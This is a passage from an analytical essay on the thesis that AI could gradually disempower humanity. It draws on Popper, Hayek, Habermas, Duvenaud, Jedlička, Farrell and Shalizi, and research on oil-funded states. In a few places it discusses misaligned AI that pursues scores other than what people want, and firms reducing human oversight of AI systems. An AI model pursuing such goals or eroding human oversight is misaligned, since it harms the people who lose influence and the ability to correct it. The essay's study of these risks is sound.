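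How far this works depends on whether ten times as many people would produce ten times as much useful creative work. Two bricklayers can lay about twice as many bricks as one, but a good design for a heat pump only has to be invented once, and then every factory can copy it. If a few hundred engineers are enough to keep improving heat pumps, the next thousand add much less. They might turn to other problems, since Popper and Deutsch both think that solving a problem reveals new ones. But some of these problems might be fascinating without anyone being willing to pay for a solution.

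People could also find new work that isn't especially creative. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds this possibility to a simulation in which automation had previously only lowered labour's share. The share now dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new human tasks appear and about 60% if they appear fast enough to balance the tasks that machines take. The simulation's values are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that labour's share fell in the earlier version partly because that version left out anything that could offset the fall.

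The abilities AI must have for the sixth claim to hold depend on who is supposed to lose influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent loss of any realistic way to restore it. Its measure of human influence doesn't specify how that influence is distributed, so a country of ten powerful people and 990 powerless ones could score quite well. AI that does most human work could be enough to disempower most people. To disempower everyone, including the ten, AI would also have to create explanations, or the society would have to get by without new ones, as Deutsch says early human cultures did.

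### Ownership, misaligned AI and concentrated power

The 990 might still own the machines. Even if wages disappear, someone has to receive the income that AI produces, and under present law that is a human being. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income. If they do, a government could tax those wages heavily and pay the proceeds to people. People with money would also still choose which films and news to pay for, so they would keep influence over culture as buyers even if machines produced all of it.

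A sceptic can go further and argue that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are really cases of either misalignment, where AI systems pursue something other than what people want from them, or a few people gaining power over the rest. Suppose that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. The few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the countries where they operate could ask a truthful and very capable assistant where events were heading. If the answer was that they would soon lose control, they would have a strong reason to make a deal with one another. It is hard to explain how the American president, the Chinese leader and the heads of the AI companies would all gradually lose power together.

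Duvenaud answered part of this objection when Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, asked why ownership wouldn't protect people. Before the Industrial Revolution, he said, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see the factories going up, but it still missed out on most of the new wealth. Similarly, kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. He thinks a small population of human owners who neither produce anything nor understand the machine economy might find that their property rights no longer give them much protection.

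These examples show that owners can lose out while they watch it happen. But the aristocrats lost power to manufacturers and the kings lost it to parliaments, so power went to other people in both cases. The examples therefore fit a concentration of power at least as well as they fit the disempowerment of humanity. Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not go on collecting some small rent forever, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument.

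His better reply to the point about making a deal is that people often see a bad outcome coming and fail to stop it. Many did before the First World War, and everyone in a growing company can watch it become more bureaucratic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, likewise expects people to hand over more and more power voluntarily, even if each AI system is loyal to its user and its developer. Still, a few dozen leaders with good advice have a much easier problem than Europe had in 1914, partly because they are so few and partly because they would be dealing with one another for years.

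Duvenaud also doubts that ordinary people would get the loyal assistants this objection assumes. A government has good reasons to stop AI from helping people build bombs, and it may be tempted to stop AI from helping them organise effective protests too. Officials would then have AI that did whatever they asked, while everyone else had a restricted version. This would make most people more likely to be disempowered, but the officials would remain in power.

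On balance, the objection succeeds against the claim that all human beings would lose influence while AI systems faithfully served their owners, but it gives much less support to the Popperian reply. A society fails Popper's test if a few hundred people control the machines and no one can remove them from power, even if humanity is collectively still in charge. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture about firms that run almost entirely without human labour, leaves open whether a few people would hold extraordinary power or everyone would lose it together, though the difference is small for the 990.

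Misaligned AI also doesn't have to be creative or want power. An optimiser is misaligned whenever the score it maximises differs from what people care about. If competition forces firms to use such a program because it is excellent at everything they can measure, people can lose a lot to it even if it never plots against them. The sceptic's question here, whether AI does what people want, is therefore different from the Popperian's question of whether AI can think.

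Duvenaud's later statements sometimes go beyond what the six claims need. He told Wiblin that a long, comfortable period might come first, in which almost everything gets cheaper and people enjoy their luxury apartments. In his account, the danger comes when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. By then, he suggested, others might call it selfish to keep an acre for one human family when the same resources could support millions of virtual beings with a stronger moral claim. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, he again discussed the loss of economic and political power, as well as why aligning AI with human interests might become unpopular.

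Duvenaud's scenario is a poor example of disempowerment by mere tools. If the virtual beings really had a stronger moral claim, they would presumably be persons, and Deutsch would want them to have a say. If they only seemed to have one, people would be giving up their land because of a mistake that critics could point out. The more ordinary story about hammers is a better example.

Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100, through gradual disempowerment or other causes. He thinks the most likely course is that people lose some influence gradually and then the rest quickly, through a coup or through AI that turns out to be misaligned. He named loyal AI advisers as the biggest reason for hope.

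### Would people let it happen?

In most of the argument so far, people lose influence with little resistance. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, regards this as the argument's main weakness. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to another, and leave out the negative feedback that slows or reverses such processes. He thinks they treat technology as if it developed by its own logic and society merely received it.

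The worker resistance Jedlička describes has many precedents. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have already struck for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and a resistance movement of people it has displaced.

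Countries also differ. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over how firms use AI. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and in different ways, and doubts that it would lead to the same permanent loss everywhere.

His most original suggestion is that the expectation of very powerful AI could change society before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI begins to improve itself explosively fast. The mechanism resembles a bank run, in which a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Expectations can also prevent the outcome people fear. If enough people believe that AI will make them powerless, they may elect governments that restrict it.

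This argument is close to Popper's, though Jedlička draws mainly on sociology. Negative feedback of this sort is a form of error correction, and it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are tools or persons. As a defence of open societies, the argument is in some ways better than the Popperian reply, because Jedlička identifies the people who would object and gives examples of how they have done so.

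But resistance depends on the same influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect to shrink. Screenwriters can still picket a studio that gets its scripts elsewhere, but the studio doesn't need to settle quickly. In the model, a strike that once cut economic output by three quarters eventually cuts it by only a sixth. Most of Jedlička's examples are of people whose work somebody still needed, and he concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived.

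Duvenaud expects resistance, and thinks it could make matters worse. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and lived on government payments, many would become full-time activists, because persuading the government to pay their group more would be the only way to get ahead. A state can tolerate some roadblocks when most people have to be at work on Monday, but he doubts that it could tolerate them from a third of the population every day. He expects governments to restrict protest or collapse. Wiblin noted the tension in people losing their political power because they had become so good at using it. Duvenaud agreed, and added that a government that no longer needed people to go to work would also have less reason to let them move about freely.

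This is plausible but far from certain. A government facing millions of angry voters might find it easier to pay them more, or to restrict automation, than to fight them. Duvenaud thinks competition from other countries would rule out restricting automation. That depends on how strong the competition will be, which neither he nor Jedlička measures.

Jedlička's argument makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely. He allows, however, that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades, and that societies which have escaped earlier traps may not escape this one. It is harder to judge whether people would act in time, because they would have to recognise what they were losing while employers and governments still needed enough of them to be hurt by a refusal to cooperate.

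## Do markets and bureaucracies take part in criticism?

The strikers and machine-breakers in Jedlička's examples objected to what particular employers had done, but gradual disempowerment mostly concerns outcomes that nobody decided on. The argument for it assumes that markets and bureaucracies produce these outcomes without anyone debating them, as when customers buy the cheapest hammer or an office applies its rules. If this assumption is false, AI systems will enter institutions that already have a working way of finding mistakes, which would make the Popperian reply much stronger.

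### Popper on unintended effects

Popper accepted part of the assumption. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* he pointed out that someone who wants to buy a house doesn't want prices to rise, but helps to raise them by entering the market. He thought the main task of the social sciences was to trace unintended effects like this one. Such a price rise is hard to criticise in the usual way, because nobody proposed it or can withdraw it. People can still criticise a government for doing nothing about it, and Popper thought that harmful unintended effects gave a democratic state a reason to step in.

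Popper used the word "institution" broadly, to cover businesses, schools, police forces and law courts, and thought that most of them had "grown" without anyone designing them. Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on *The Poverty of Historicism*, quotes his warning that no one can make institutions foolproof: "Institutions are like fortresses. They must be well designed and properly manned." According to *The Open Society and its AI*, professionals such as lawyers, accountants and civil administrators do this work.

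According to *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014), Popper thought people could discuss and change their laws once they stopped regarding them as magical taboos. A tax office has no opinion about its own rules, so whether anyone discusses them depends on who works there and who can complain.

### Hayek on prices and losses

*Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the translation of a lecture the economist Friedrich Hayek gave in 1968, explains how an economy can get rid of mistakes that nobody has discussed. Hayek argued that competition is useful only because people don't know the relevant facts in advance, just as no one would hold a race if they already knew the winner. In an economy, these facts include which goods people will want and who can make them most cheaply. Competition reveals them by disappointing some of the people who thought they knew.

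Suppose a baker opens a shop because she thinks her neighbourhood wants rye bread. It doesn't, so she loses money and closes. Someone else rents the shop and sells noodles. The street now has a more popular shop, though nobody explained what was wrong with the old one. Hayek thought prices mainly guide what people produce, rather than how hard they work. Prices also change without regard to merit, so a person's work can lose its value for reasons unrelated to anything that person did.

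This looks a lot like conjecture and criticism, with the baker's plan as the conjecture and her losses as the refutation. Hayek himself compared competition to science and cited Popper in a footnote. He thought the main difference was that scientists look for general regularities, whereas competition uncovers particular and often temporary facts, such as what one street will buy this year.

He would have disliked the claim that markets optimise. An organisation such as a firm or a ministry has a single ranking of goals, but a market has only the goals of the many people who trade in it, so there is no total for it to maximise. The correction is fair but does little to weaken the case for gradual disempowerment. A market still rewards profitable plans and ends loss-making ones, and this selection doesn't require anyone to ask whether profit was the right test.

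Hayek saw the absence of argument in markets as an advantage. He thought that in a democracy nobody could order the changes in pay that an economy needs, because people would demand proof that each change was necessary and no one could supply it. Competition brings about these changes without such proof, through what he called "impersonal coercion". Once a few people succeed with a new method, everyone else has to copy them or lose income. The owner of the hammer company, who buys robots because a competitor has them, is coerced in this way. Hayek thought this was how societies improve, and he feared majorities that could stop the first few people from experimenting.

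He conceded that no one can measure how well competition works in the cases that matter, because that would require knowing all the facts it should have uncovered. The best available evidence is that societies with more competition have discovered more, which he thought history showed emphatically. But in that history, people did most of the buying. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. So a firm in such an economy usually fails because it has displeased people, who have money to spend largely because they work. If AI-run firms did most of the buying, competition could remove mistakes just as efficiently, but a mistake would then be whatever displeased those firms.

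### Elimination and criticism

The baker could tell from her losses that something was wrong, but like the gardener with the yellow tomato leaves, she had to guess the cause. Perhaps the bread was too expensive, or the neighbours were eating less bread in general.

An error can be corrected by elimination or by criticism. In elimination, a firm or a product fails and its mistakes disappear with it. In criticism, someone says why a rule is wrong and the rule changes. Popper drew a similar contrast between Einstein and an amoeba in *Objective Knowledge* (1972). Both proceed by trial and error, but the amoeba dies with its mistakes, while Einstein could look for the faults in a theory and give up the theory instead of dying with it.

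A life insurer might introduce a claims form that requires the policyholder's signature. The policyholder is dead, so no family can complete the form. If the market corrects this mistake only by eliminating the insurer, families tell their friends, new customers go elsewhere, and after some years a competitor takes over the business. No one has to work out that the form was the problem, and whatever the insurer did well may disappear with the company.

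Suppose that on the first morning a clerk refuses to send a form back to a widow over a missing signature. The clerk tells her manager that the husband can't sign because he has died, and that his death is the reason for the claim. The manager deletes the signature box by lunchtime. This takes almost no effort and corrects the mistake without changing anything else.

Suppose instead that the form belongs to a state office that pays pensions to widows. The office has no competitors and can't go bankrupt, and few people choose a government because of a form, so elimination hardly operates here. The office has to rely on its clerks and on complaints from widows, journalists and lawyers.

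The assumption behind gradual disempowerment is right about prices and rules, which contain no arguments, but wrong if it means that markets and bureaucracies have so far worked without criticism, because the people inside them criticize. The clerk's refusal is explicit influence. It works partly because the office needs someone to process its forms, which also gives her implicit influence.

### Habermas on money and administrative power

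Organisations can lose this kind of criticism even without software. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas explained how in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). People can act together by talking until they agree. Someone makes a claim, the others can ask for reasons, and they go ahead once the reasons satisfy them. This is slow and may end in disagreement. Money and administrative power let people skip it. A shopper and a shopkeeper need to agree only on the price, and an official can demand a form by a certain date because there is a penalty for not sending it.

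Habermas thought that large modern societies couldn't do without these shortcuts, but he worried about their spread into parts of life that depend on people understanding each other, such as families, schools and public debate. He called this spread the "colonisation of the lifeworld". The lifeworld is the stock of shared understandings that people draw on when they talk. For example, a man whose marriage and health have broken down may need somebody to understand his situation, but a welfare office can only assign him to a category and pay him a benefit.

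Habermas also saw an important difference between the two shortcuts. A buyer and a seller can both walk away, but someone who receives an order is at a disadvantage and can ask what right the other person has to give it. Administrative power therefore depends on people accepting it as legitimate, and that acceptance has to come from outside the chain of command. A clerk who objects to an absurd rule can appeal to what the legislature meant by it, but the baker has no one to appeal to when her customers prefer noodles.

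Hayek and Habermas agree that markets coordinate people who haven't agreed on anything, but Hayek mostly welcomed this and Habermas wanted to limit it. Both views are a problem for the Popperian reply, because they imply that a large part of an open society is coordinated without argument. But both men probably underestimated how much argument goes on inside organisations. Hayek wrote that only the managers' knowledge can have any effect there. The clerk with the claims form is a counterexample, and such cases are common in offices.

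### Why officials argue about goals

Political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi study this question in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They begin with a common picture of bureaucracy, in which leaders give orders and the people below them distort those orders. In this picture, AI would be the perfect subordinate. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that managers would be able to say "jump" and millions of AI agents would ask how high.

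Farrell and Shalizi reply that carrying out orders is only part of what officials do. They draw on Herbert Simon, who studied both organisations and AI and found that officials at every level revise their goals as well as the means of reaching them. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. A program could have found the best plan once someone had decided how much each goal should count, but officials had to make that decision, and they couldn't do it by calculation.

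Cornelissen's chapter opens with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's remark that where people agree on ends, only technical questions remain, and experts or machines can settle those. Cornelissen thinks Popper had trouble here, because his idea of rationality suits choosing means much better than choosing ends. If so, "piecemeal social engineering" is a misleading name for what good officials do, because they must also work out what a policy is for, while an engineer testing a bridge already knows its purpose.

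Officials do much of this work when they handle unusual cases. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who compared officials with algorithms that make the same decisions. An official who meets a strange case uses it to understand the policy better, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, perhaps with great confidence. Farrell and Shalizi think that all statistical models have a version of this problem, because training improves their average performance but makes them worse at rare cases.

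They also cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner on public consultations. A language model can sort thousands of comments into themes, but it tends to miss the one comment that raises a problem nobody had thought of, and that comment may be the most useful.

### AI models as social technologies

Farrell and Shalizi had already developed part of this argument with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025. They argued that it is a mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents, and compared them to markets and bureaucracies, which also turn what huge numbers of people know into something simple enough to use. A price summarises a long chain of production that the buyer doesn't have to understand. A language model summarises a large body of writing, so a person who asks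 a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

All such summaries leave things out. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. Market prices may leave out the harm done by carbon emissions unless a government adds it through a carbon tax. Farrell and colleagues argue that these technologies work only because individuals can notice changes in the world, revise their beliefs and come up with new goals. Even the institutions that keep these technologies in check, such as peer review for print and deposit insurance for banks, exist because people fought for them.

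They judged in March 2025 that AI systems were still very far from having these human abilities. Models have improved enormously since then, so that judgement needs fresh evidence. But the comparison with markets and bureaucracies doesn't depend on it. The comparison supports Deutsch because, in it, people are the source of new beliefs and goals. It also supports gradual disempowerment because it suggests what could go wrong when an office replaces its clerks with a model. If the model does not revise goals, one social technology is running another, with fewer of the people who used to correct them both.

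### What software would have to replace

The people in a bureaucracy don't always correct it. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A program would have had no career to protect and might have reported the true harvests, but officials could have fed it false records. Farrell and Shalizi expect something like this if senior officials in China start using language models to assess their juniors, whose staff write many of the documents that the models would read.

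Software is also better at noticing absurdities than it was in 2019, when Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote, and their contrast fits a simple classifier much better than a modern chatbot. A chatbot could point out that a dead man can't sign a form, and could write a clearer memo about it than most clerks. It would have more trouble with a fact that isn't in the file. A clerk may know, for example, that everyone in a village missed the deadline because the only bus from there stopped running in March.

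Even if the office gave the software that information too, pointing out a problem would still differ from refusing to go along with it. If the manager insists on the signature, the clerk can refuse, and the manager then has to persuade her, discipline her or find someone else to sign. She can also go to her union or a newspaper. The office's managers decide whether the software may raise objections, who reads them and what happens next. If the objections become a nuisance, the managers can switch them off.

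An office is also more likely to catch mistakes when its decision-makers differ. If 499 of 500 clerks returned the widow's form without thinking, the office would still learn of the mistake from the last one. If every branch uses the same model and it misses something, there may be nobody left to catch it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for money they often did not owe, shows how long an agency can keep repeating a mistake.

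Outsiders such as the widow can still complain, but it is harder to complain about a system that no one can explain. Farrell and Shalizi describe how grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few broad grades. Grain elevator owners bought wheat from farmers and mixed good grain with poorer grain until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. The farmers felt cheated, but they struggled to organise against a system that looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble saying what an AI system has done to them. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies which use language models will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect, so they don't conclude that officials will get their way. They also bet that these bureaucracies will cause more conflict, some of it very strange.

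*The Open Society and its AI* proposes redesigning software so that civil administrators can question how it is working, and developing it in the open so that outsiders can inspect it. Both remedies would help the clerk and the widow make their case, but they wouldn't give the office a reason to keep employing the clerk.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Offices may keep their clerks anyway. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change society about as slowly as electricity did, and expect people to stay in control of it. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the spread of those products through society. In slides on the essay, Narayanan gives language models as an example of the first stage and AI code editors as an example of the second, and says the gap between a model and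 a product is big. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, the essay puts adoption decades behind technical ability, because adoption is limited by how fast organisations and regulators can change. Aalborg University teaches the essay in a course on AI policy, and summarises it as concluding that existing institutions are enough to maintain human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect jobs to change more than they disappear. When machines took over much physical labour, many workers moved to operating and supervising them. They predict that a growing share of human work will likewise consist of directing and checking AI systems. They think businesses will want this, because poorly controlled AI systems make too many mistakes to be worth using. The clerk would then oversee the software that processes the forms, and she could still complain about the signature box.

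This is a serious objection, and it relies on the kind of error correction Hayek described. If one insurer sacks all its critics and another keeps some, the first will go on making mistakes, such as sending forms to people who have died, and will lose customers to the second. The argument works well when a firm bears the losses from its own mistakes, but less well when other people bear them. A factory doesn't lose customers because its smoke drifts over another town, and software that sets prices can overcharge buyers who have no other seller. A pension office that wrongly turns down a thousand widows may even save money. In these cases competition provides no reason to keep the person who would have objected.

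People who supervise work also see different things from people who do it. Suppose 25 clerks decide 1,000 pension claims a day, and one claim in 500 is so unusual that the rules produce an absurd result. Together, the clerks see two of these a day. If software decided the claims instead, and two clerks checked a random 2% of its decisions, they would look at 20 claims a day and see an absurd result about once every 25 working days. They would find more if the software flagged uncertain cases, though Farrell and Shalizi warn that a model may give no sign that a case is unusual. The two clerks could notice patterns across thousands of decisions that nobody at a single desk would see, but somebody would have to pay for the time to look.

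Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to spend less and less on human oversight. They argue that companies which insist on strict oversight will lose out to companies that let AI systems decide more for themselves, because the systems will be faster and there will be far too many decisions for people to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, predict that poor control will be bad for business. The answer probably differs between industries. An airline that cut back on checking would soon have a crash, while a firm that screens job applicants may never find out whom it wrongly rejected.

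The slow pace is only a partial answer, because gradual disempowerment is supposed to be slow. A delay of several decades gives people time to notice problems and write better rules, which is roughly what Popper wanted from piecemeal reform, but it also gives them time to lose skills. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once people expect machines to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it, even while the machines are not yet good enough to do it. The first supervisors of a pension office's software would be former clerks who had dealt with odd cases for years, but their successors might never have handled a claim and might not recognise an absurd one in the sample.

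## Oil-funded states: losing influence to a resource that does not think

A state that replaces its pension clerks with software still gets most of its money from people who work. A government with enough oil can do without much of that money. Scholars of the Middle East have argued since the 1970s that this frees rulers from depending on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues treat oil-funded states as a precedent for what AI could do. Oil can't guess, criticise or want anything, so if oil money has reduced people's influence, people can lose influence without a rival mind taking it from them.

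### How oil money frees a ruler

Suppose a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70. Economists call the other $60 rent, meaning income that comes from owning something scarce. A rentier state lives largely on such income. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) summarises a narrower definition by Hazem Beblawi, who edited *The Rentier State* (1987) with Giacomo Luciani. In Beblawi's version, foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people produce it, while everyone else distributes or spends it.

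A ruler funded by oil needs much less from the population. European kings who wanted more tax often had to give the taxpayers' representatives a say in return, but a ruler with oil can avoid this bargain by keeping taxes low. Oil money also pays for state jobs and subsidies, which give people a reason to support the ruler, and it helps the government crowd out independent groups that might have organised an opposition. If people still protest, the money pays for soldiers and police. Citizens lose much of their implicit influence because the state can run without their taxes or most of their work.

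Kuwait's merchants lost their political influence to oil within a lifetime. Before oil, the town lived on pearls and sea trade, and the ruling Al Sabah family depended on the merchants for money. When Sheikh Mubarak raised taxes around 1909, some of the richest pearl merchants left for Bahrain with their boats and crews. He cancelled the taxes and sent envoys to persuade them to return. In 1938, the year drillers found oil, the merchants got a later ruler to accept an elected council. The council tried to gain control of the oil company's payments, among other things, and the ruler dissolved it within months.

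Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946. The government used the money to build free schools and hospitals, gave citizens state jobs, and bought land from merchant families at generous prices. It didn't need an income tax, and Kuwaitis still don't pay one. Ross cites research by the political scientist Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. The merchants' threat to sail to Bahrain had worked because Mubarak needed their money, but forty years later the ruler would have lost almost no revenue if a merchant had left.

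Kuwaitis kept some explicit influence. They have elected a National Assembly since 1963, and its members have often embarrassed ministers. But the emir appoints the prime minister, voters can't dismiss the emir, and emirs suspended the assembly in 1976, 1986 and 2024. Most citizens have lived comfortably throughout, despite their lack of power.

Kuwait's foreign workers have even less influence. They make up most of the population and do most of the work in private firms, so the country couldn't run without them. But they can't vote, and an employer can usually replace any one of them. These workers are a large exception to the Popperian reply's assumption that people keep influence over whatever cannot do without them.

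### Does oil hinder democracy?

Ross tested whether countries like Kuwait were typical. He used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to check whether a country's oil exports, relative to its economy, predicted its democracy score five years later on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Larger oil exports were associated with lower scores, and a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, whose fuel exports were 46% of GDP in 1995, lost about 1.5 points.

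The effect was larger in poor countries. Ross's model predicts that a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 each would lose 0.93 points after finding oil worth $10 billion a year. With an income of $8,000 each, it would lose 0.16 points.

Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This fits the rentier theory, since farming employs many people and the money usually goes to private owners first. Ross found that metals and other minerals did as much harm as oil, but later studies found the effect only for oil. The later finding is a problem for the view that the number of workers explains the effect, because mines don't need many people either.

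Ross also tested possible mechanisms. When he accounted for how much a government relied on personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. In separate tests, government spending accounted for 7% of the effect and military spending for 6%. These measures are rough, but they leave most of the effect unexplained. Ross also quotes a sceptic, John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes had ever led people in the Middle East to demand democracy. Heavy taxes there had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels hadn't asked for parliaments.

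A more serious problem is that Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. When Ross tried it, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data from 1800 to 2006 to test whether countries became less democratic as their oil income grew. They found no such general tendency. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight showed the predicted pattern, while in 19, democracy and resource income tended to rise together.

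Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They agreed that oil had made little difference before the 1970s, and argued that this was because a few foreign companies had controlled most of the oil trade outside the West and kept much of the rent. During the 1970s governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, this raised the governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

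From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate, about 1.7% a year. From 1981 to 2002, the annual rate was 3.7% for countries without oil and 1.6% for countries with it, but only 0.7% for major producers. At these rates, a dictatorship without oil would have a 56% chance of becoming a democracy over the 22 years, while one with oil would have a 29% chance.

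Andersen and Ross also objected to how Haber and Menaldo had judged individual countries. Many oil producers became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved further toward democracy in the same period. Looking only at the oil producers hides this difference, so it can't show whether oil held them back.

The change after the 1970s is good evidence for the rentier theory, because Kuwait's oil was the same substance in 1965 and 1985 and the main difference was who received the money. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they couldn't prove nationalisation caused the change, because they lacked reliable data on when each government took control. Their results also depend somewhat on the year chosen for the break. Oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within the producing countries after 1984, so many other factors affected how these people were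 governed.

### Where the dispute stands

Researchers still disagree about how oil affects authoritarian governments. In a review of the field, Ross (2015) found robust evidence that oil makes them last longer. But Brooks and Kurtz wrote in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* (2022) that the field was perhaps further from a consensus than it had been a decade earlier. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the effect may be mostly confined to the Middle East. Oil seems to have the opposite effect in Latin America. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

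Some newer studies better separate cause from effect. A dictator may pump more oil because he needs money to stay in power. To avoid this problem, Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the location of sedimentary basins, the geological formations where oil can form, because rulers don't choose where they are. Cassidy found that oil made countries richer but less democratic, and left their governments less able to collect taxes.

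*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive, roughly as the rentier theory predicts.

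An average rise of 9 points can still include some transitions that go very badly. The India Forum's *Fragile Petrostates and the Green Transition*, which draws on case studies including Iraq and Nigeria, reports that losing oil income usually causes a crisis in fragile states, with leaders clinging to power and new violence breaking out.

Government oil money has probably helped dictators survive since about 1980, though the size of the effect varies a lot from place to place. The evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. Andersen and Ross cite several studies in which oil kept authoritarian governments in power but had no effect on democracies on average. Gradual disempowerment is supposed to happen to people who already have influence, including voters in democracies, so the best evidence from oil is about a somewhat different group, people who live under dictatorships.

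### Norway's institutions came first

Norway is the usual counterexample. It has a great deal of oil and is one of the world's most secure democracies. It has put its oil income into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its voters can dismiss the government that manages the fund.

When Norway found oil in the 1960s, it already had competitive elections, honest officials, working courts and a critical press. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that these institutions controlled the scramble for oil money and "corrected mistaken policy decisions". That is close to what Popper would have predicted. Norway was also fairly rich, so its politicians were in no hurry to spend the new income. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden doubts that countries in a very different position could easily copy Norway.

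Evidence from other countries gives some support to this explanation. In a 2019 study, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries which were already quite democratic did not. A follower of Popper could fairly conclude that oil is dangerous mainly where people already lacked a good way to remove their rulers.

Norway's government never stopped depending on its people's work and taxes. Fuel exports were 13% of GDP in 1995, less than a third of Kuwait's figure, and oil provides about 30% of government revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norwegians therefore had both good institutions and a state that depended on them, and a single country can't show which of these protected their influence.

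Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, studied 939 Brazilian municipalities that received royalties from offshore oil. A national formula sets each municipality's share based on its population, the oil price and lines drawn out to sea from its coast, so mayors have no control over how much they get. Across four elections between 2000 and 2012, a typical large increase in royalties raised a mayor's chances of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points where institutions had been weak beforehand, and made no clear difference where they were strong. In the municipalities with weaker institutions, mayors used the money to hire more staff and spent more on their campaigns.

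This is weaker evidence for institutions than it looks, because the study measures their strength mainly by how much local tax a municipality collected in 2000, as a share of its economy. A town hall that collects a lot of tax may have better officials, or it may just depend more on its residents, and Kulveit and colleagues would expect that dependence to protect people too. Bhavnani and colleagues partly address this with a second measure, the number of local councils through which residents oversee schools, policing and planning. Royalties helped mayors less where there were more such councils. However, this test covers only two elections, and the researchers advise caution because the oil money may itself have affected the councils.

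### Would income from AI work like income from oil?

Kulveit and colleagues apply the rentier theory to a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies. Such a state has less reason to worry if its citizens are angry. Redistribution could keep people out of poverty, but it would also give the state power over them, because it could threaten to stop the payments they live on. Kuwaiti merchants, by contrast, could once threaten to withhold their taxes. Duvenaud expects people on such payments to campaign for larger shares, and he agreed with Wiblin that this would also give them a reason to want one another to have less influence.

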